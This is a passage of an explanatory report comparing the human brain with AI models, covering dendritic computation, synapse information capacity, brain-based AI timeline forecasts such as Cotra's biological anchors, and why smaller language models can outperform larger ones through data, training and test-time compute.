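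The best evidence that this complexity can be useful comes from testing a simulated neuron on tasks. In *What can a neuron compute* (2026), researchers adjusted the strengths and positions of the synapses on a simulated rat pyramidal cell until it could classify images and sounds. It did much better than a standard artificial unit or a simple leaky neuron. It also solved 10-bit parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. A single standard artificial unit cannot do this even for two inputs, because the answer flips whenever one input changes. The cell's performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA mechanisms or simplified the shape of the dendrites.

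But an algorithm with full access to the simulation found those settings, and we don't know whether a living neuron could learn them. We also don't know whether living dendrites work as independently as the simulated ones. Eyal and colleagues calculated that a human pyramidal cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes on its dendrites at once, compared with about 14 for a rat's. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) points out that recent recordings in living animals found such isolated events to be much rarer than earlier work had suggested. If the branches of a real neuron mostly act together, the neuron is closer to a single artificial unit than the simulations imply.

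The brain's high energy use is still a fair reason to think that its large dendrites do something useful, and so that a cortical neuron is worth more than one artificial unit. But it doesn't show how many units a neuron is worth, and the number may depend on the task. A neuron may be worth one unit for adding up evidence and a whole network for computing parity.

### Fewer neurons, denser networks

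The shape of neurons also affects how they connect. Kanari, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Of mice and men*, compared layers 2 and 3 of the cortex in humans and mice. A cubic millimetre of this tissue holds about 25,700 neurons and 1.18 billion synapses in humans, compared with 137,600 neurons and 2.66 billion synapses in mice. That is about 46,000 synapses per neuron in humans and 19,000 in mice. Human neurons in these layers also have about twice the total dendrite length of mouse neurons.

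Kanari and colleagues then built computer models of a column of each cortex, both with the same radius. They placed reconstructed neurons in the columns and looked for points where one cell's output fibre came within two thousandths of a millimetre of another's dendrite. They picked connections at random from these possible contacts until both networks had the same connection density, 4% of the maximum.

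They compared the networks by counting directed simplices, which are groups of neurons in which every pair is connected and all the connections run the same way, from a first neuron to a last. The largest group of pyramidal cells had 13 members in the human network and 10 in the mouse network, and the human network had about three times as many groups. Yet the human network had fewer pyramidal cells (10,621 compared with 14,377), and each received fewer connections from the others on average.

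Enlarging the mouse neurons to human size did not reproduce the human pattern. Kanari and colleagues attribute that pattern to the dense branching of human dendrites near the cell body. *Uncovering the Basis of Human Connectome Complexity*, a 2026 conference abstract, also finds in models that the shapes of human neurons make networks more complex.

These wirings are models, and Kanari and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with real circuits because they chose the connections at random. No one has shown that animals with more such groups think better. But the model does show that ranking two tissues by neurons can give the opposite order from ranking them by the structure of their connections. Assigning each neuron a fixed number of parameters would not capture that difference in structure.

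### How many bits a synapse stores

Synapses might seem easier to convert, because a synapse and a weight both have a strength. Larger synapses are generally stronger, and *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used this relationship to estimate how many different strengths a synapse can have.

Electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories, show a few places where the output fibre of one neuron made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have the same history of activity, so if activity set their size exactly, they would be equally large. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely activity sets it.

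Bartol and colleagues found 17 usable pairs and measured the volume of each spine head, the small knob on the dendrite where a synapse sits. The two volumes in a pair were nearly identical, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of their mean. Across the sample, the largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest.

They then calculated how many sizes would fit into this range if an observer had to sort synapses into the right size 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With a spread of 8.3%, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it. That gives log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26 sizes, which take log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits to tell apart. With a stricter threshold of 76%, there would be 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

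The 4.7 is a number of bits, but *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites the paper for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse". A synapse with 4.7 states would hold only 2.2 bits, so anyone who calculated the brain's memory from that sentence would get less than half the right answer. The error matters little in Sharma's paper, which assumes a round 10¹⁵ bytes for the brain's memory, more than either reading gives.

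Even the correct figure is uncertain, because it rests on 17 pairs of synapses from one region of the rat brain. It also describes how much information a synapse's size could store, not how much the synapse transmits each time it is active. Synapses often fail to release a signal when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging out this randomness to a precision of 8.3% takes 145 incoming spikes if the synapse responds half the time, and 1,306 if it responds one time in ten. At one spike per second, that takes between 2 and 22 minutes, whereas a computer reads the exact value of a weight every time.

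A synapse with 26 possible sizes holds the full 4.7 bits only if all sizes are equally common, and in the rat tissue small spines far outnumbered large ones. A 2023 paper, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, applied a different method to several mammalian datasets and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Its estimate for spine volume in the rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits, a little over half of the 4.7 bits reported in 2015.

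The number goes up if we also count the information a synapse stores in its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) treats the choice of partner as a second store, whose upper limit is the logarithm of the number of possible targets. If a new synapse could grow on any of 1,000 neurons, its position could hold up to 10 bits, twice as much as its size can. This kind of storage is plausible in adult brains because their connections keep changing. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* (2016) cites turnover of up to 15% of spines per day in the sensory cortex of rodents and 5% in the motor cortex. It is much harder to say how much of this capacity a brain can write and read back.

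### From synapses to parameters

Experiments on language models have found that a parameter stores about 2 bits of learned facts, or about 3.6 bits of memorised random data. Multiplying the number of synapses in a brain by the bits each one stores, then dividing by one of these figures, gives an equivalent number of parameters.

| Synapses in the brain | Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Equivalent parameters |
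| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | 2 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.7 | 2 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁴ | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 × 10¹³ |

At 4.7 bits per synapse, the highest result is about 18 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from the tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses. If we include the lowest of the newer estimates, as in the last row, the highest result is about 45 times the lowest.

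The conversion also compares a limit on what a synapse's size could hold (4.7 bits, from Bartol and colleagues) with the amount that training actually put into a parameter (2 to 3.6 bits). Many models store each weight in 16 bits, so a synapse would be worth about 0.3 parameters if we compared what each could hold. We can't yet compare what each has learned, because nobody has measured how much a brain's learning stores per synapse.

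Counts still support the conclusion that, on present evidence, the brain's synapses can probably hold more information than any AI model with a published size. Even the lowest estimate in the table gives the brain 19 times as many parameters as Kimi K3.

The brain's total synapse count is much less informative about any particular task. A language model has no limbs to move and no heartbeat to regulate, so a fair comparison would include only the synapses a person needs for the same work. If these were a tenth of the total, every figure in the table would fall by a factor of ten. No one knows the right share, and it surely differs between chess and conversation.

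### How often each part works

Brains and AI models also use their parts at very different rates. *More than MACs* puts the average firing rate of neurons in the human brain at 0.7 spikes per second, so a typical synapse receives a signal less than once a second. A language model uses each of its active parameters for every token. Servers also save energy by batching, which means loading a parameter from memory once and applying it to many users' inputs. Suppose a server produces 50 tokens per second for each of 100 users. Each active parameter is then used in 5,000 multiplications per second, about 7,000 times the rate at which signals reach a typical synapse. Matching the brain's work per second, as some forecasters try to do, therefore requires a very different exchange rate between synapses and parameters than matching its storage.

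Reuse also lets a network work with fewer parameters. A convolutional network, a common design for images, can detect edges by applying the same filter of nine weights at every point of a picture. A brain can't move a synapse around the visual field, so it needs separate wiring for each part of the scene. Covering a million points that way would take nine million connections, compared with the convolutional network's nine parameters. Language models similarly apply the same weights to every token in a document.

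Many of the brain's synapses may therefore be near copies of one another, so a count of synapses would overstate how much distinct information they hold. Some of this duplication is useful, since each copy can adapt to its own place. But a network that shares its weights could match a circuit of near copies with far fewer parameters than the circuit has synapses.

### Losing synapses while gaining ability

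The number of synapses in a brain changes as a child grows up, so a child's brain can be compared with an adult's without converting synapses into parameters. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in the frontal cortex of people who had died at ages from birth to 90. In 1979 he reported that synaptic density peaks at the age of one or two, about 50% above the adult average, and falls until about 16. In 2011, Petanjek and colleagues found an even larger change in the prefrontal cortex, where the density of dendritic spines in childhood was two to three times the adult level and kept falling through the twenties.

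During these years children learn to read, do algebra and plan ahead, while the density of their synapses drops by a third or more. The total number of synapses falls proportionally less, because the brain is still growing for part of this time.

Losing synapses may not be what makes children more capable, since they are also gaining knowledge and their nerve fibres are gaining insulation that speeds up signals. The early surplus may also matter, because experience can select useful connections only from those that exist. If so, the peak count would be a better guide to what a brain can become than the adult count. But anyone who converts synapses into parameters has to pick an age. At a fixed rate, a cubic millimetre of a two-year-old's frontal cortex would be worth one and a half times as many parameters as the same volume of an adult's.

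## How did AI forecasts based on the size of the brain turn out?

For decades, forecasters have predicted when AI will match human ability by estimating how much computing a brain does, working out when computers will be able to do as much, and adjusting for whatever the comparison leaves out. The most thorough forecast of this kind, published in 2020, gave about even odds that AI would transform the world by 2050. That date now looks too late, but uncertainty about the number of synapses explains only a small part of the error.

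### Early versions

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010. He started from the retina, the part of the brain whose calculations researchers understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. By 1999 Moravec had moved his forecast to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure, and expected human-level AI in the late 2020s.

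Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about the AI, because a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what a brain has learned. Later forecasters therefore asked how much computing it would take to train such a system. They still needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, and in 2020 Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report on this for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One method starts from the number of synapses. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receives between 0.1 and 2 signals per second, together they handle between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. The forecast published in 2020 adapted Carlsmith's work and put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. That works out to between 0.5 and 100 operations per signal.

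### Cotra's calculation

That forecast came from Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her main method has four steps:

1. She assumes that the model needs ten times as much computing as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". This is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second.
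2. She converts this into a number of parameters. Existing networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed might process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. That gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴, which she notes is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.
3. She estimates the training data from the parameter count *P*, using the formula 1,700 × *P*^0.8. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this comes to about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.
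4. She multiplies the number of data points by the length of each one in subjective seconds, and by the FLOP per subjective second.

The length in the last step is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for learning to run a company. With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the calculation gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra uses probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this case is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

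She calls the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she treats short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. She adds three more "anchors" from biology and gives each of the six hypotheses a probability.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computing done by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
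| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, about 32 seconds per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (750 million), years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, about 8.8 hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computing done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

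The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, assuming that the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. The lifetime anchor starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, but Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because AI models need so much more data than people do. She raised it again because a company would probably have built a transformative model already if it took so little compute.

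These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. A 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI describes how Cotra turned the figures into dates. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also expected developers' spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She compared what a developer could afford each year with what training might require, which gave a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

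### Is the brain a useful guide at all?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected forecasting AI from the size of the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either turns it into intelligence. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps per second in sequence and may need far fewer operations in total for the same job.

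On this view, the computing needed for human-level AI falls as researchers learn more about how to build it. Biology provides an estimate only for a process with no design knowledge, and forecasters would also need to know how much the requirement falls as knowledge grows.

The energy example shows that a machine need not match the brain's use of a resource, but it doesn't make the brain's computation irrelevant. Computation is much more closely tied to thinking than power consumption is, and AI models have become more capable as developers devoted more computation to them.

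Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training Cotra describes, and that computing was probably not the only obstacle. But Cotra projected that by 2060 they could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on very long tasks, and that by 2100 they could afford as much computing as all animals in history have done. Karnofsky concluded that it would be at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and gave it a 50% chance by then. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism addressed assumptions the forecast does not make.

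This defence works much better for late dates than for early ones, because the brain can show how much computing is enough but not that less would fail, and the same is true of synapses. Yet Karnofsky also gave bounds for 2036. He put the chance of transformative AI by then at 10% or more and found anything above 50% hard to understand. Those bounds depended partly on how quickly computing and algorithms would improve, which turned out to be the weakest part of the forecast.

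### What went wrong

According to the essayist Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most forecasts by early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander thinks Cotra got most of the hard parts right, including the enormous spending on data centres, but his view is that her main mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve.

The relevant quantity is *effective compute*, the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Tom Davidson used it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy that built on Cotra's work. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and algorithms have tripled in efficiency in each of the two years since the reference year. The model's effective compute is then 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

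Alexander takes Epoch AI's measured growth rates from an analysis that John Crox published in 2025. This report compares them with the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical compute | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year. This is probably a mistake, because the same essay gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.5 times a year, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's model. The comparison in the table is still a little unfair to Cotra, since she expected spending to grow faster before 2025.

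Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from a single study of image recognition. Researchers retrained leading models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The computing this took fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a broader task, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. Later research found that algorithms instead improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. But even the unadjusted figure amounts to an improvement of only 1.7 times a year, so most of the error came from the evidence she chose.

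Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness at the time, but mentioned it only in passing while criticizing her reliance on chips getting ever cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn objected that the forecast was overconfident because she had used single fixed values for the growth rates instead of ranges. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

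### How much an error about the brain matters

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range is around 10³⁵ FLOP, which is 10¹² times as much. If training compute grows by a constant factor g each year, reaching that level would take 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Arrival, starting in 2020 | Shift from a tenfold error in the training requirement | Shift from a tenfold error in the brain's computing |
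| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 30.2 | 2050 | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

Growth of 2.5 times a year leads to 2050, Cotra's own date, which is another reason to doubt that she expected 3.6.

Cotra's method uses the estimate of the brain's computing twice, so an error in that estimate changes the forecast more than an error by the same factor in the training requirement. If the brain does a tenth of the computing she assumed, the model needs a tenth of the FLOP per subjective second and a tenth of the parameters. With fewer parameters, it needs only about a sixth of the data, so the training requirement falls about 63-fold. The tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses still moves the date by less than five years, while the error in the growth rate moves it by 18.

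The growth rate matters so much because it compounds every year, whereas an error about the brain enters only once. The anchors also matter, because they could be off by far more than a factor of ten. The medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which shifts the forecast by about 18 years at the slowest growth rate in the table and 7 at the fastest.

Davidson's model had put the automation of the whole economy at around 2040. Crox made two changes to it. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the work of AI research, and used this to cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox's overall estimate of about 2030 also allows for slower growth. Alexander reports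 the 2030 date as the result of Epoch AI's growth rates, but it also depends on the lower training requirement.

The 2.5% estimate is a judgement that Crox admits is hard to ground in data, so the new requirement may be wrong too. But unlike the old requirement, it is based on what AI models can do rather than on the brain. If Crox is roughly right, the step from the brain's size to a training requirement caused about as much error in these forecasts as the growth rates did, and the synapse count itself caused much less.

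### The counting argument and the models of 2026

Cotra's central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is about 107 times the size of Kimi K3 and 50 times the size that Elon Musk gave for Grok 5. Both models are smaller than the lowest value in her range, 10¹³ parameters, although models of undisclosed size may be larger.

The gap in computation is even wider. A network does about two operations per active parameter for each token, and Cotra's figures for human reading speed imply about three tokens per subjective second. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 does about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, less than a thousandth of her estimate for the human brain. By the same method, she estimates 10¹² FLOP per second for a mouse's brain. Kimi K3 therefore does a little less computation than a mouse's brain and has about three times as many parameters as the mouse has synapses, yet it did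 the expert work in astrophysics described earlier.

Models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they may use far more computing on a problem than the figure per subjective second suggests. This makes network size an even poorer guide to what the whole system can do. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used all of them for every token, so it did more computing per token than Kimi K3 does. The difference in ability between the two must come from something other than computing per token, such as better training.

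None of this refutes the anchors outright, because they concern transformative AI, which has not yet arrived. The lifetime anchor is probably wrong, but the higher anchors could still be right. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 10.7 times a year, effective compute would have passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP during 2025, yet AI has not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

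Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out as well. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a person. By February 2026, models had gone far beyond tasks of a few seconds and were close to tasks of a day, without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to give a model useful feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can complete. She explicitly allowed that skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. If they did, models may need much less training than her medium and long horizons imply, and the longer tasks they can now complete are no evidence against the short one.

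The human brain still needs far less data to learn than AI models do. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 3,000 years, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years, to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on more than ten trillion tokens, which is over 3,000 such lifetimes. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, since people also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and start life with abilities shaped by evolution. But AI models needed an enormous amount of prior training to approach a child's ability to learn a new game in an afternoon.

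The brain may be able to learn from so little experience because it has so many synapses. A person has far more synapses than waking seconds in a lifetime, whereas developers usually train a language model on many tokens per parameter. If so, the counting argument could be wrong about how many parameters expert work requires but right about how many are needed to learn as efficiently as a person. Nobody has yet tested this by training a network with 10¹⁴ parameters on a human lifetime's worth of experience.

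## Why can a smaller language model outperform a larger one?

A smaller language model can outperform a larger one because performance also depends on the amount and quality of a model's training text, how developers train it and how long it works on an answer. All of these have changed a great deal since 2020. But the belief that bigger models are better began with solid evidence, and part of it still holds.

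### What the 2020 scaling laws got right

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's parameter count was a very good guide to its loss, as long as the model had enough data and training. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent tokens and their positions. The loss fell in proportion to 1/*N*^0.076, where *N* is this parameter count, so each doubling of *N* cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the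 loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. For ten times the compute, they suggested a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and MT-NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

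### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that these models were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. They trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher and did better on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

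Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- *L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data.
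- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks.

The constants in the original paper were inaccurate because the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the result worse. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a published graph, fitted it again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to the two DeepMind models.

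| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (about 6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla loses 0.031 by being smaller but gains 0.057 by seeing more text.

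The formula also estimates how far size can make up for a lack of data. With only Gopher's 300 billion tokens, a model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. With fewer than about 190 billion tokens, no number of parameters would be enough. A person would need some 60 lifetimes to read that many tokens, which counts against the suggestion that the brain learns from so little experience because it has so many synapses. But this evidence is weak, because the formula describes one way of training one kind of network, and the largest model used to fit it had 16 billion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that scaling laws are local descriptions of data, with slopes that differ between experiments.

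Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the very different advice from Kaplan and colleagues to the training schedule, which gradually shrinks the adjustments to the parameters. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so training on less data looked worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the difference to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the token table, which is a large part of a small model. In a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, the table holds 39 million of about 124 million parameters, or 31%. In their model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, it holds about 5%. Leaving it out therefore changes how fast models appear to grow.

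### Training small models for longer

Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives a best ratio of around 20 training tokens per parameter, ten times the ratio Cotra assumed for a brain-sized model. This ratio minimises the loss only for a given training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users saves money by training one for longer. Researchers call this overtraining. Gopher was trained on about 1 token per parameter, Chinchilla on 20 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 1,900. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports that SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 15,000 per parameter.

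Llama 3 8B, for example, has about a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters but scored almost as high on MMLU, with 66.6% in tests by Alibaba's Qwen team for the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation, a fifth more than Chinchilla. But it needs much less compute to run, so its total compute use falls below Chinchilla's once each has generated about a trillion tokens.

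Longer training is probably only part of the explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for Llama 3 8B, slightly worse than Gopher's, yet Llama scored well above Gopher on MMLU. The difference may come from cleaner data, or from test questions that appeared in the training text.

### Better data and better teaching

In the Qwen report, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters, beat the older Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of 15 tests. The newer generation was trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the older one, and its developers added material on science, programming and reasoning. The larger model scored higher mainly on tests of broad knowledge, such as MMLU (86.1 against 83.6), while the smaller one was well ahead in programming.

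Within a single field, training on specialised data can help a smaller model outperform a larger one. On an exam in German tax law, *SteuerLLM*, a specialised model with 28 billion parameters, scored 28%, compared with 19% for the larger, general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. The higher score doesn't show greater cognitive complexity, because the exam covers only one subject.

A small model can also learn from a large one, a method known as distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next, whereas in distillation the small model, or student, learns to copy the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to all the possible next tokens. The Qwen team found that this gave its smaller models better results than its full four-stage programme of further training, with a tenth of the computing time. However, the student's parameter count doesn't reflect the computation used to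 train the teacher.

Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do without changing its number of parameters. The model tries to solve problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The Qwen team trained its largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In 170 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

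### More work on each answer

A small model can also catch up by doing more work on each question, most simply by trying several times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 75% chance of at least one correct answer in 27 attempts, which is higher than the chance that a model that is right 20% of the time succeeds in a single attempt.

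Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared models given the same training compute and the same compute for answering. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model 27.3%. The answering budget allowed 27 attempts by the smaller model and about two by the larger one. The smaller model was also trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the larger one, so the result reflects both overtraining and repeated attempts. Overtrained models performed better on all eight tasks.

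All these models had fewer than a billion parameters. The measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which is fair for a program that a computer can check but much less fair for legal advice, where somebody has to recognise the right answer among 27.

A model with the same parameters can also get quite different scores depending on how long it reasons before giving a single answer. Qwen3 lets users limit how many tokens it uses for reasoning, and the Qwen team reports that its performance improves consistently as that limit rises.

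### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active. The table shows the Qwen report's results for base models, which have not yet had further training such as reinforcement learning. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and EvalPlus tests programming.

| Base model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | MMLU-Pro | EvalPlus |
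| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 59.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 17 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 68.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 17 | 56.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 72 | 58.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 32 | 65.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 61.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 14 | 61.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 4 | 50.6 | 63.5 |

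The models' scores don't follow the order of their total or active parameter counts. DeepSeek-V3 has the most total parameters, but Qwen3-14B beats it on both tests. Qwen2.5-72B has by far the most active parameters but ranks seventh of nine on MMLU-Pro. These results call for some caution because the Qwen team tested its own models, although it used the same procedure for its competitors' models.

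Comparing models within the Qwen3 family gives a better idea of how much inactive parameters help. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, but it does far better than the 4-billion-parameter model and about as well as the 14-billion-parameter one. It scores lower than Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, though the two have almost the same total number of parameters. On these tests, inactive parameters clearly help, but less than the same number of active ones would.

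### Capability density and the densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to put all these improvements into one number. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it actually has. If a 4-billion-parameter model gets a score for which the reference design would need 12 billion, its density is 3. They calculated it like this:

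1. They trained small reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula that gives the loss for any size and amount of data. The loss covers only the answers to test questions, including the reasoning steps.
2. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so Xiao and colleagues used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score.
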